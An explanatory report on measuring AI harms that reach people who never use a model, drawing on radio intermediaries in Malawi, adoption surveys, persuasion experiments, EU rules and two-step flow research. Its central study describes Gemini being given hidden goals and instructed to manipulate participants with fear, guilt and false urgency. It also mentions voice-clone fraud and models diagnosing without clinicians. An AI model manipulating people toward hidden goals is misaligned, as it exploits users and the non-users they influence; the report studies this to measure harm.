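# Measuring AI model harms that reach people who never use the model

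## Users, non-users and the routes between them

An AI model's output can affect people who never used the model, such as when a presenter reads a chatbot's answer on air, a nurse acts on one, or a man repeats one to his mother. Most evaluations of AI models measure only whether the answer was accurate and whether the user came away believing something false. Researchers have not settled how much harm reaches non-users or how to measure it.

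In this invented example, a presenter at a rural station in Malawi runs a weekly farming programme. Several callers have described yellow streaks on their maize leaves, and he has no agronomist to ring, so he types the description into a chatbot. The chatbot's answer is grey leaf spot, a fungal disease, along with the name of a fungicide, and he reads this out on air. A woman who owns no phone hears the programme, thinks of her own plants, and buys the fungicide with money she had saved for school fees. Her maize actually has streak virus, which insects spread and no fungicide treats. She sprays twice, but the virus keeps spreading, and by harvest she has lost most of the crop as well as the money.

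The presenter is the *user* because he gave the model an input and read its output directly. The woman is a *non-user*, a person affected by the output who never interacted with the model. The presenter is also a *human intermediary* because he passed the output on. This term covers users who repeat a model's output or act on it in ways that affect others. The *direct effect* is the change in the presenter, who now holds a mistaken belief about maize. The *indirect effect*, or spillover, is the change the model caused in non-users through him: the woman's belief, her purchase, her lost crop, and whatever followed if she advised a neighbour to spray too.

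A person is a user or a non-user only with respect to a particular output. A lawyer in Lilongwe who consults a chatbot every day is still a non-user of the answer he hears on the same programme in his car. The number of people reached by others' chatbot use can therefore exceed the number who never use a chatbot.

Something similar to the invented case already happens in Malawi, so far with better results. Devex's *The AI apps helping the world's low-income farmers work smarter* describes Christina Matsenga, a farmer without a smartphone whose goat had stopped eating. A farmer support agent photographed the goat, sent the pictures over WhatsApp to a chatbot called Ulangizi, and read the recommended treatment aloud to her in Chichewa. Otherwise, she would have had to travel 25 miles to see a government adviser. The non-profit Opportunity International designed Ulangizi, and its agents generally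 look after 150 to 200 farmers each, according to Gondwe's Associated Press article *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025). Microsoft says hundreds of agents have been trained as intermediaries for farmers without phones. At that caseload, even 200 agents would connect one chatbot to 30,000 to 40,000 farmers.

These cases also show that the line between users and non-users can be unclear. Ulangizi accepts spoken questions and can reply in audio. A farmer who speaks into the agent's phone and hears the reply is a user, even though the account belongs to someone else, but if the agent asks the question and relays the answer, the farmer is a non-user. The company's logs might look the same in both cases.

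### Four routes to a non-user

The presenter's route is repetition, in which a user passes on what the model said in a broadcast, a sermon or a conversation. The non-user receives a claim, which she may believe, doubt or mishear. To study this route, a researcher would ask listeners what they now think about streaked maize and what they did about it.

A model can also affect non-users through other people's decisions. A clinician who consults a model and changes a prescription, or a farm adviser who consults one and orders a different seed, may never mention the model or give a reason. Asking the patient what she believes would not reveal the model's influence, so the researcher has to look at what happened to her. The same intermediary can both pass on a model's answers and act on them. Patrick Napanja, an agent in southern Malawi, told Gondwe that he used to struggle with some of the farmers'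 questions and now turns to the app. That will sometimes mean reading a reply aloud and sometimes using it to decide what to do with a sick plant.

Other users publish the model's text, images or audio, so the audience gets the output itself. Farm Radio International's *Radio and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a guide for African broadcasters from a non-profit that works with them, gives the example of Tingo AI Radio in Lagos, which has no human broadcasters and uses AI for both news and music. Because published material leaves a record, researchers can sample it, check it against the facts and estimate its audience from ordinary listening or readership figures, without having to reconstruct a private exchange between two people. A presenter who reads a reply word for word is close to publishing it, but he belongs with the repeaters here because he asked the question, had the chance to doubt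 the answer and lent it his own credibility.

The last route is deliberate use against someone. The same guide describes cloned voices that impersonate relatives in distress to extract money, and deepfakes, which disproportionately target women and girls. Good Governance Africa, a research organisation, describes an audio deepfake from Nigeria's 2023 presidential election in which the candidate Atiku Abubakar appeared to discuss rigging the vote. In such cases the model does what its user wants and the user is not misled, so testing the model's accuracy or surveying its users' beliefs would not detect the harm. The useful measures are how often a model refuses such requests, how often people get around the refusal, and how many victims appear in police, bank and helpline records.

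From here on, this report focuses mainly on repetition and decision. In both, the harm starts when a model gives a wrong answer to a sincere question and an honest person relies on it. Ordinary evaluations already look for such answers, so evaluators could easily mistake the result for users for the result for everyone. They are unlikely to do so with fraud and sexual deepfakes, where the victim is clearly someone other than the user.

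### What a user-level metric records

A *user-level metric* is a measure of harm computed only from data on users or their conversations. For example, researchers may question people before and after a chat to measure how far their beliefs moved, or have experts grade a sample of transcripts for errors.

In the presenter's case, the survey would find one man with a mistaken belief about a plant disease, which does him no harm if he grows no maize. The graders would find one wrong diagnosis, and a careful grader might mark it as serious. The metric can therefore catch the error, but it records nothing about the audience, the fungicide or the field. It would have given the same result if the presenter had asked out of curiosity and told nobody. Collecting more transcripts does not help, because no transcript contains the information that distinguishes the two situations.

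Grading the transcript can understate or overstate the harm to listeners. Suppose the chatbot had correctly warned that streaks along the veins suggest a virus, against which spraying is useless, but the presenter had dropped the warning for lack of time. The transcript would pass, and the woman would still lose her crop. Or suppose the chatbot had been wrong, but the presenter had called the agriculture ministry before going on air. The grader would then record a serious error that never aired. In its checklist, Farm Radio International tells broadcasters to ask whether someone has independently fact-checked AI-assisted material before it airs, which a transcript does not show.

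User-level data can miss benefits to non-users as well as harms. Alex Maere, a Malawian farmer whose land a cyclone had ruined, told Gondwe that he planted potatoes on Ulangizi's suggestion and sold more than $800 worth. If an agent relays equally good advice to a farmer without a phone, that farmer's gain is missing from the data, just as the invented listener's loss is. A count of harms to non-users therefore does not measure the overall effect on them, but it is the count needed to decide how much harm an evaluation has overlooked.

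### How many people use chatbots, and how many listen to the radio

Most people in the world do not use generative AI, though use is rising quickly. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The share was 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. OpenAI now counts more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. That would be about one person in seven if each user were a separate person, but some people are probably counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's own research acknowledges this can happen when one person has several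 accounts, devices or cookies.

In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 49% use chatbots, including 24% who use them daily, and 51% do not. Microsoft's figure for the country is much lower, at 31.3%, mainly because it uses device data to estimate who used a product within one quarter, while Pew asked people whether they ever use chatbots. Pew's 51% overstates how many Americans have no direct contact with a model, because six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries above search results. Someone who types a query and reads the summary fits the definition of a user, and at least one adult in ten must be doing so without using chatbots.

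How Americans use chatbots matters as much as how many use them. Some uses probably affect mainly the user, such as entertainment (25% of adults) or companionship (4%). Others reach people besides the user. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, and much work is done for someone else, such as a client, pupil or patient. A fifth of adults get medical advice from chatbots, but Pew did not ask who the advice was for.

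Across most of Africa, use is far lower. Microsoft's first-quarter estimates, as listed by iAfrica, are 23.1% in South Africa, 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya, and under 8% in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia. The individual figures deserve some caution, because in the late 2025 edition of the data Microsoft lacked enough information on many Sub-Saharan countries and assigned them their region's average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). There is little doubt that use is low, though, given how many people are offline. Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025) reports that in surveys of 39 African countries between late 2021 and mid-2023, four in ten people said they never used the internet. Language is another barrier. An earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI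 Diffusion Report*, found that countries such as Malawi, where the main languages have little digital text, use AI less even after adjustment for income and internet access.

Radio reaches many of the people whom chatbots do not. The survey network Afrobarometer interviewed about 51,000 people in 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025. Of these, 59% said they got news by radio at least a few times a week (Afrobarometer, *How Africans get their news is changing*). The full analysis, *La manière dont les Africains s'informent évolue* (Conroy-Krutz, Amewunou and Amakoh, 2026), breaks the figures down by group.

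| Get news at least a few times a week | Radio | Social media | Other internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 59% | 50% | 38% |
| Rural residents | 60% | 34% | 24% |
| No formal education | 53% | 22% | 13% |
| Post-secondary education | 61% | 84% | 71% |

Radio's audience hardly changes from one row to the next, while the internet's shrinks to a fraction of its size. Regular radio news listening has fallen ten points over a decade in the 28 countries surveyed throughout, but among people with no formal education, radio still reaches more than twice as many as social media. Only 13% of respondents read a newspaper regularly, but Conroy-Krutz and colleagues warn that this figure may understate the influence of print, because radio and television programmes pick up so many newspaper stories. The same caution applies to figures on chatbot use.

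The survey asked about news, whereas the invented listener was following a farming programme. Farming programmes also have large audiences. Farm Radio International's broadcasts reach nearly 25 million listeners in 41 countries, according to *AI Farm Radio*, a page from CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership. When the organisation invited farmers to phone in with questions, so many did that only about one caller in ten got a timely answer. That kind of backlog would give a presenter reason to use a chatbot. Some listeners act on what they hear. Ghana News Agency's *Sustainable agri-radio programming* cites a 2010 study in which 39% of farmers in actively listening communities took up a practice after a radio campaign began promoting it. Farm Radio International ran that study itself, and the communities were taking part in the campaign, so a passing remark on air would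 presumably have less effect.

Presenters can pass chatbot output on to a large audience, but nobody has counted how often they do. A 2023 survey cited in Farm Radio International's guide found that 60% of Zambian journalists used AI tools, and that 73% of those who did had no formal training in AI. The guide also cites a 2025 study of four African countries in which many practitioners, particularly in radio, made little use of AI.

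### The question and three answers

Population figures don't show how much harm goes unmeasured. Non-users may be numerous and still suffer little if few intermediaries pass errors on or few listeners act on them. The opening case doesn't show the total either, because it is one example in which almost all the harm falls on people outside the conversation. In other cases the harm falls on the user, as when a man follows bad dieting advice from a chatbot and tells no one.

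The *missed share* is the part of a model's total harm that user-level metrics leave out because it falls on non-users. Its size is disputed, and it could be small, comparable to the harm that users suffer, or most of the total.

There are three views on how much of a model's harm reaches people who never use it. The first is that the share is small enough for researchers to measure only users, who are most strongly exposed to the output and whose changes of belief an experiment can attribute to the model. The second is that most of the harm reaches non-users. This view draws on a study of reported AI incidents and on the "two-step flow", the older idea that media reach much of the public through a few attentive people whom others consult. The third is that nobody can know the share in advance, so researchers should compare whole communities with and without a model and count harm to users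 and non-users alike.

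## The case for measuring effects on users

The argument for measuring only effects on users is based on what researchers can measure well. It does not assume that non-users are unharmed, and none of the research groups whose work supports it claims that they are unharmed.

When people repeat a model's answer or act on it, any effect on non-users begins with a user. The presenter in Malawi had to get the wrong diagnosis before his listener could hear it. A developer who makes the model better at diagnosing maize diseases therefore protects them both, and doesn't need to know how many people listen to the programme to do so.

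For the same reason, a developer can often compare two models without counting non-users. Suppose one model misleads 4 in every 100 users, another misleads 2, and one other person is misled for every two misled users. The totals are 6 people and 3, so the second model still does half as much harm. This fails if the two models' errors spread differently. If the first model's mistakes are about dieting and its users keep them to themselves, while the second model's are about crop diseases and each misled user misleads five others, the totals become 4 and 12. Counting only users would then make the second model look less harmful, even though it misleads three times as many people.

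Researchers can also run ordinary experiments on users. They can randomly assign people to talk to the model or read a leaflet, question everyone before and after, and attribute the difference between the groups to the model. This is much harder with a radio listener. Nobody assigned her to the programme, she may not know that the advice came from a chatbot, and she has probably heard about maize from her neighbours and a seed dealer in the same week.

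Researchers can also measure effects on users before a model is released, when the company needs results to decide whether to go ahead. The company can recruit volunteers to talk to the model, but there is no village or radio audience to study yet.

Effects on users should also be easier to detect because they are usually larger. Someone who spends 15 minutes with a chatbot gets all its arguments, while her brother may hear one sentence about it at dinner. The number of participants an experiment needs grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people. If most chains of repetition are also short, as research on online sharing suggests, few people beyond the user would be affected. Still, small effects on each listener can add up when the audience is large, and an experiment with too few participants would not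 detect them.

### The harmful manipulation study

Google DeepMind's work on manipulation shows how much an experiment on users can establish. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people to measure how much the company's Gemini 3 Pro model could change people's beliefs and behavior. The participants were in the United Kingdom (3,590), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762), and the topics were public policy, finance and health. The company used the same methods to produce the manipulation results in the model card it published when it released the model.

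The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. This definition excludes persuasion with sound evidence.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, while the others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering savings into the riskier of two funds. They told it to use specific manipulative techniques with half of the chatting participants, and only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone or inventing information with the other half. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiment measured the effect of conversation beyond that of biased reading material.

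Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two decisions. These seemed to have real consequences, but the non-profits, funds and supplements involved did not exist. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaigning non-profit. In finance, they could ask to speak to an adviser and stake extra bonus money on the investments they had chosen. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser about a food supplement and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

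Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between *efficacy* and *propensity*. Efficacy is how much more often people changed their beliefs or acted as the model urged after a chat than after reading the cards. Propensity is how often the model used any of eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

The table gives efficacy as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not. A ratio of 1 means chatting had the same effect as reading the cards. The first figure in each cell is for the model instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only a goal.

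| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the same view more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Donated, staked or gave up money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model had its largest effects in finance. Among people who began by preferring the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the model instructed to manipulate them, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. That is a large difference, though the odds ratio of 3.44 corresponds to slightly less than double the switching rate, not triple. About 62% then staked bonus money on their choice, compared with 52% of card readers.

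Behaviour changed less than belief. In public policy, 39% of people who talked to the model given only a goal were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34% of card readers. The differences in policy donations, requests for financial advice and both health decisions were small enough to be due to chance.

The health results are harder to interpret because the health cards were unusually persuasive. Among readers who were neutral or already leaned the way the cards argued, 58% of those who read health cards came to hold their view much more strongly, compared with 17% of those who read finance cards. A low odds ratio for health may therefore mean that the cards worked well. Participants also found the health conversations more repetitive and less helpful, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of the model's safeguards on medical topics.

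How often the model used manipulative techniques was a poor guide to how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. When it was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one technique, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal, but in most comparisons the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging outsiders with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of techniques they tested. The counts of techniques are also uncertain, because a second AI model made them, and it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples. The counts cover only the policy conversations.

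Even so, the result is a good reason to study people as well as transcripts. Someone who graded only the transcripts would have rated one version of the model more than three times as manipulative as the other, and would have had little idea that participants responded similarly to both.

Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to act on the policy and health conversations, although fewer of them came to hold their views more strongly. A developer who tested only British and American users, or who asked only about beliefs, would have missed this. The results from these three countries might not hold in Malawi.

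Akbulut and colleagues recorded what each participant believed, signed and paid during the session, but nothing about anyone the participant talked to later. They acknowledge that studying one person at a time only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or whole societies. They also do not cover people who use a model to write manipulative material for others.

The experiment is unlikely to have produced much spillover, because participants had to attend a debriefing and pass a quiz on it before leaving. This would have discouraged most of them from recommending a fictional fund to a friend. Being able to debrief participants is an ethical advantage of studying users, since researchers cannot correct a false belief in a stranger who heard it from a participant.

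This study also differs from the presenter's case in that Gemini had a hidden goal, whereas the presenter's chatbot made a mistake. The study therefore shows how far a model can push people when someone has told it to, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary wrong answers mislead them. Researchers could study that with much the same design, by checking whether people know more or less about a subject after asking a model about it.

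### Longer conversations and simulated users

Some harms to users build up too slowly to show up in a single session. Each reply from a chatbot may look harmless while a lonely student comes to depend on the chatbot over several months. Most safety tests would not detect this, because they score single replies to prepared prompts.

Interactive evaluations are a proposed solution. The evaluator follows one or more whole conversations and looks for changes in the user, such as a shift in mood, worse decisions or growing reliance on the model. Live volunteers give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive and researchers must not harm them. Records of real conversations are more natural, but companies seldom share them. Having another model play the user is cheapest and puts no one at risk, but simulated users may not behave like real ones. Supporters of interactive evaluation accept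 that controlled studies of individuals can miss wider changes, such as changes in how a profession works.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the most extensive example with simulated users, a public benchmark with 809 metrics. Each metric describes one behaviour that is either good or bad for the user, such as recommending professional help or making a student's decisions for them. The team tests each metric in six scenarios, three with a teenager and three with an adult, which makes 48,540 conversations across ten models. One model plays the user and puts pressure on the model under test, and a judge model decides whether the behaviour occurred. When experts reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts, they agreed in about 80% of assessments.

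The ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. In physical health, they avoided the undesirable behaviours in only 34.9% of tests, mainly because they offered diagnoses and recommended medicines without involving a clinician. A model that does this for a patient would presumably also do it for someone asking on behalf of a relative.

MIT Media Lab warns that ImpactBench scores do not directly measure effects on users or how often the tested behaviours occur in everyday use. No real person takes part in the conversations, so nobody's beliefs or health can change. Developers can use ImpactBench to identify which behaviours to fix, but they would need to study people to find out whether fixing them helps anyone.

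The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, warns against relying on measures because they are convenient. It compares evaluators who measure a model's behaviour instead of its effects on users to the drunk man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. The same objection applies to measuring effects on users instead of effects on everyone. A defender of user-level metrics could reply that a partial measurement is better than none, as long as evaluators say what it leaves out.

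### How long a change of mind lasts

Studies of users can also show how long an effect lasts, because researchers know whom to contact again. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, an AI model or a human tried to persuade participants by text chat to adopt a position on British policy. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. A comparison group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

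Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again. Right after the conversation, AI had moved this group by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and human persuaders had moved it by 7.3. By the follow-up, the AI effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human effect to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the model raised donations by about 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

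The rapid fading probably limits how much reaches non-users through conversation. Someone whose opinion has almost returned to where it started has little reason to keep arguing for the new one, so most repetition would have to happen early. But fading does not undo actions people have already taken. If the presenter forgets about grey leaf spot within a month, his listener has still lost the money she spent on fungicide.

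These experiments also give some idea of how hard small effects are to measure. With 2,782 people, the 95% confidence interval for AI's remaining effect ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Measuring an effect of that size on the participants' relatives would be at least as hard, and the researchers would first have to find the relatives.

Users may not stop errors from spreading. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner had lied or made things up. Most of these participants were not professionals with a duty to check claims, and clinical trials would need to test whether clinicians do better. But an ordinary user could easily believe a false claim and repeat it in good faith.

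### What the EU code requires developers to assess

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety section, available in English as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must assess four specific risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; large cyber-attacks; and loss of control over a model.

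The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It specifically mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Companies commit to describing how the harm could occur, testing their models, estimating how likely and severe the harm would be, and monitoring models after release.

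This wording extends beyond users. Many people in a large population have never opened a chatbot, and manipulating a minister matters mainly because the minister's actions then affect everyone else. The suggested methods include surveys and community consultations about effects on "natural persons, including vulnerable groups". Under monitoring, the code lists dialogue with "affected stakeholders" separately from end-user feedback.

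But these methods are only examples, and companies can choose others. None of these passages describes an effect that passes from a user to someone else, so a developer could reasonably see an experiment like Akbulut and colleagues' as the main test of this risk. The presenter's mistake would probably fall outside the definition, because nobody was targeting him or his audience. The code does list a tendency to produce misinformation as a possible source of systemic risk, which gives a company a reason to consider honest errors under another heading.

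The AI Act comes closer to describing harm to non-users. *Recital 29*, which explains why the Act bans certain manipulative systems, covers systems that distort one person's behaviour in a way that seriously harms "that or another person or groups of persons". This includes cases where manipulating a user harms someone else. However, the recital concerns prohibited systems and gives developers no method for measuring such harm.

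### The one-step flow argument

Another argument for concentrating on users comes from political communication. In *The One-Step Flow of Communication* (2006), the political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Jarol Manheim argued that the two-step flow, which relies on well-informed "opinion leaders", was ceasing to hold in the United States. Campaigns had learned to divide the public into narrow groups and send each person a message designed for people like them, and Americans were less attached to the clubs, churches and other groups where they used to talk things over.

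Under the two-step flow, a friend or colleague helped people work out what a news story meant for someone in their position. Bennett and Manheim thought that targeted messages increasingly included this interpretation, because the sender already knew enough about the recipient to supply it. These opinion leaders would then matter less, and would more often reinforce what people already thought than change it. If Bennett and Manheim were right, measuring the effect on each recipient would capture most of the total effect.

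Private chat seems to fit this argument even better than targeted advertising, because a voter using a chatbot types in what she cares about, which an advertiser would have to guess. She can ask what a new rule means for her own pension, object to the answer and get a reply within seconds, with nobody else present. She might once have put many such questions to a well-informed friend.

The fit is imperfect, partly because it is unclear how much tailoring adds to a chatbot's influence. Akbulut and colleagues note that one earlier experiment found personalised messages significantly more persuasive, while another found only small gains. Trusted people may also keep their influence. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human strangers and caution that its advantage may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows.

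A more basic problem is that the argument applies only to people the medium reaches. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments skip the first step by paying people for their attention. In one of theirs, a chatbot raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher did about as well. After including the cost of getting voters' attention, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional methods, but that conventional methods were much easier to scale.

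People who do not use a chatbot receive its message only if somebody passes it on. For most of the world, a chatbot's influence therefore still has to pass through a user first. Wider adoption will make this less common but will not end it, because people who use chatbots also hear what other users pass on, for example on the radio or from their doctors.

Tailoring answers to the user can even make things worse for people at the second step. A chatbot fits its answer to the details one person has typed, so the answer may be wrong for anyone whose situation differs. The woman listening to the radio in Malawi could not add details about her own maize or ask a follow-up question, as the user could.

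## The case that most effects lie beyond the user

People repeat what they read and hear, so if enough users repeat a chatbot's answers, most of the people it affects will be non-users. Sociologists first made this kind of argument about newspapers and radio. In their two-step flow model, news reaches *opinion leaders*, the attentive people whom others consult, and these leaders pass it on.

### Voters in Ohio and women in Illinois

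The idea came from *The People's Choice* (1944), a study by Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet of how voters in Erie County, Ohio, made up their minds in the 1940 presidential election. Interviewers spoke to the same 600 people every month from May to November, so that they could question people soon after they changed sides. Another 1,800 people gave only two interviews each, which let the researchers check whether repeated questioning was changing the answers.

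To find opinion leaders, the interviewers asked people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked their advice on a political question. Those who said yes read and heard more about the campaign than other voters did. Elihu Katz, Lazarsfeld's student and later his co-author, recalls in *His Master's Voice* (2022) that few voters changed their minds, but those who did credited other people as often as they credited radio or newspapers.

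The researchers relied entirely on self-reports. They did not interview the people the opinion leaders said they had advised, and someone who enjoys arguing about politics can easily overestimate their arguments' effect. Katz concedes that the two-step flow was at this point "still a hypothesis".

Katz and Lazarsfeld tried to do better in Decatur, Illinois, in the summer of 1945, and reported the results in *Personal Influence* (1955). They asked more than 700 women what film they had last seen and whether they had recently tried a new brand of household goods, changed their clothes or hair, or changed their opinion on a public issue. The women named whoever had influenced them, and interviewers then looked for those people to ask for their accounts. Different people influenced others on different subjects. Husbands influenced their wives on politics, while young women advised older ones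 on fashion.

On politics, the two sides often gave different accounts. In *Media Sociology*, a long attack on the Decatur study, Gitlin (1978) pointed out that few people confirmed the role someone else had given them.

| Share who confirmed their part | Household goods | Fashion | Public affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People named as having taken advice | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| People named as having given it | 71% | 61% | 37% |

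Gitlin also pointed out that 58% of the changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that the woman could remember. He thought this discredited the two-step flow in politics, since the media seemed to have changed most of these opinions directly.

His two objections partly weaken each other. If more than 60% of the people named did not confirm a political conversation, then memories of such conversations were unreliable, and some of the women behind the 58% may have had one and forgotten it. The other 42% fits Katz and Lazarsfeld's claim that ideas "often" flow through opinion leaders, but it does not support the stronger claim that most ideas do.

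Gitlin's larger complaint was that the opinion leaders did not really lead. To find experts on public affairs, interviewers had asked the women which people they trusted to keep up with the news and explain it, so the experts were bound to be people who repeated the media. Gitlin compared this to studying the effect of streets on death rates during a flood, when the streets only carry the water. This is a good objection to concluding from Decatur that the media are weak, but it doesn't undermine the case for counting non-users. If a presenter adds nothing to a chatbot's answer, the harm to his listeners comes even more clearly from the chatbot.

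The Decatur study also looked for changes of mind, so it was likely to miss people who had no opinion until somebody gave them one. Joseph Klapper, another of Lazarsfeld's students, later argued that the media are especially effective on new issues, because the audience has no existing view to defend. The invented listener in Malawi likewise had no opinion about grey leaf spot before the programme, and no existing belief that would have made her doubt the presenter.

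### Doctors and a new drug

In a 1957 review, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, Katz compared several studies that each used a different method to identify opinion leaders. In one, interviewers in a small New Jersey town asked 86 people whom they turned to for advice, and treated anyone named at least four times as a leader.

The best data came from a study of doctors in four Midwestern towns. The researchers asked all the relevant doctors to name their closest colleagues, then searched pharmacy records for the date on which each doctor first prescribed a new antibiotic. The doctors named by many colleagues adopted it earliest, and close colleagues tended to start prescribing it at about the same time. Doctors usually heard about the drug first from a drug company's representative, then exchanged opinions with colleagues, and finally read a journal article that confirmed what they had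 heard.

This evidence is stronger than Decatur's because prescriptions are on record, whether or not anyone remembers the conversations behind them. It also closely resembles the way a clinician's use of a chatbot would reach patients. But two friends who adopted a drug together may have seen the same sales representative or read the same journal, so one did not necessarily persuade the other.

The review concluded that these studies largely confirmed the hypothesis, with an important refinement. Opinion leaders followed the media more closely than others did, but other people still influenced these leaders more than the media did. A piece of news could therefore pass through several people before reaching someone who had not followed it in the media. Katz was not an outside reviewer, since he had worked at the research bureau behind these studies.

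Katz was more critical of the idea in his last account of it. He wrote that two steps are "probably too few", that people swap the roles of adviser and advised, and that influence tends to come from equals. He added that some people belong to no network at all. A model's errors may never reach these people through conversation, though they could still hear them on the radio. Katz also credited the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who argued in the 1890s that newspapers shaped the conversation even of people who did not read them. "One pen suffices to set off a million tongues," Tarde wrote. The people he described are comparable to those who don't use chatbots today.

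### The two-step flow on Twitter

Social media let researchers trace who passed what to whom without relying on people's memories. Wu, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Who says what to whom on twitter*, separated media organisations, celebrities, bloggers and other prominent accounts from ordinary ones. About 20,000 prominent accounts produced roughly half of the links that ordinary users received. But almost half of the information that came from the media reached ordinary users through an intermediary. Most of these intermediaries were ordinary users. They had more followers and more exposure to the media than the people they passed information to, much as the two-step flow would predict.

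Receiving a link is a weak form of influence, because many people scroll past it. Researchers at Columbia University and the French institute Inria looked at clicks instead. Martineau (2016) reports in *New study highlights power of crowd to transmit news on Twitter* that 61% of nearly 10 million clicks on a random sample of news stories came from links that readers had shared, and the rest came from the news organisations' own posts. The organisations' posts still got a large share of the views, so people were apparently more willing to open a story when someone they followed had recommended it.

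More recent work has moved away from the two-step model. *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) also uses Twitter data and finds that influencers, people with a large presence on social media, have taken over part of the opinion leaders' role. Someone with a million followers is closer to a broadcaster than to a well-informed neighbour, so the effect of a chatbot's answers depends a good deal on which kind of person passes them on.

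These studies found that 42% of opinion changes in Decatur, almost half of media information on Twitter and 61% of clicks came through other people. The figures measure different things, so an average of them wouldn't be meaningful. The share was large enough to matter in every case, but it was a majority only for clicks.

None of the three figures is a good estimate of the missed share for AI models. The women of Decatur had radios and newspapers, and everyone in the Twitter data had Twitter, so nearly all of them could have got the news directly. A farmer without a phone can't get a chatbot's answer directly, so intermediaries matter more for her than they did in Decatur, but we can't infer from this how much of a chatbot's output reaches her.

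Thousands of newspaper readers can repeat the same story and reinforce each other, but a chatbot may give each person a slightly different answer, so some of its errors will reach only one user. Such an error spreads only if that user has an audience. The two-step flow therefore applies to chatbots only to the extent that their users are people others listen to.

### Intermediaries who already use models

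Radio presenters are among them. For *AI in Cameroonian Newsrooms*, Nfor (2026) interviewed 12 English-speaking journalists and editors, eight of whom worked in broadcasting. One presenter at a private station said that when a caller asks about an unfamiliar subject, such as a health problem, "I just prompt AI, and it gives me what I have to say." This closely resembles the invented case from Malawi, except that the question is about health rather than maize. A reporter at the state broadcaster also uses AI during live commentary because it is instant.

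Others used it under time pressure. A television reporter admitted having AI process a complicated court story in under five minutes, just before the main evening news, and felt guilty about skipping the usual editorial steps. All 12 said their newsrooms had no clear policy on AI. One said local journalists cannot afford paid subscriptions and use the free versions instead. An evaluation that covered only a company's best model could therefore miss the free model whose answers journalists broadcast.

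Twelve interviews can show that something happens but not how often. Nfor approached 44 people. Seven agreed to take part because the subject interested them, and Nfor found the other five interviewees through referrals. Journalists who don't use AI would have had less reason to volunteer.

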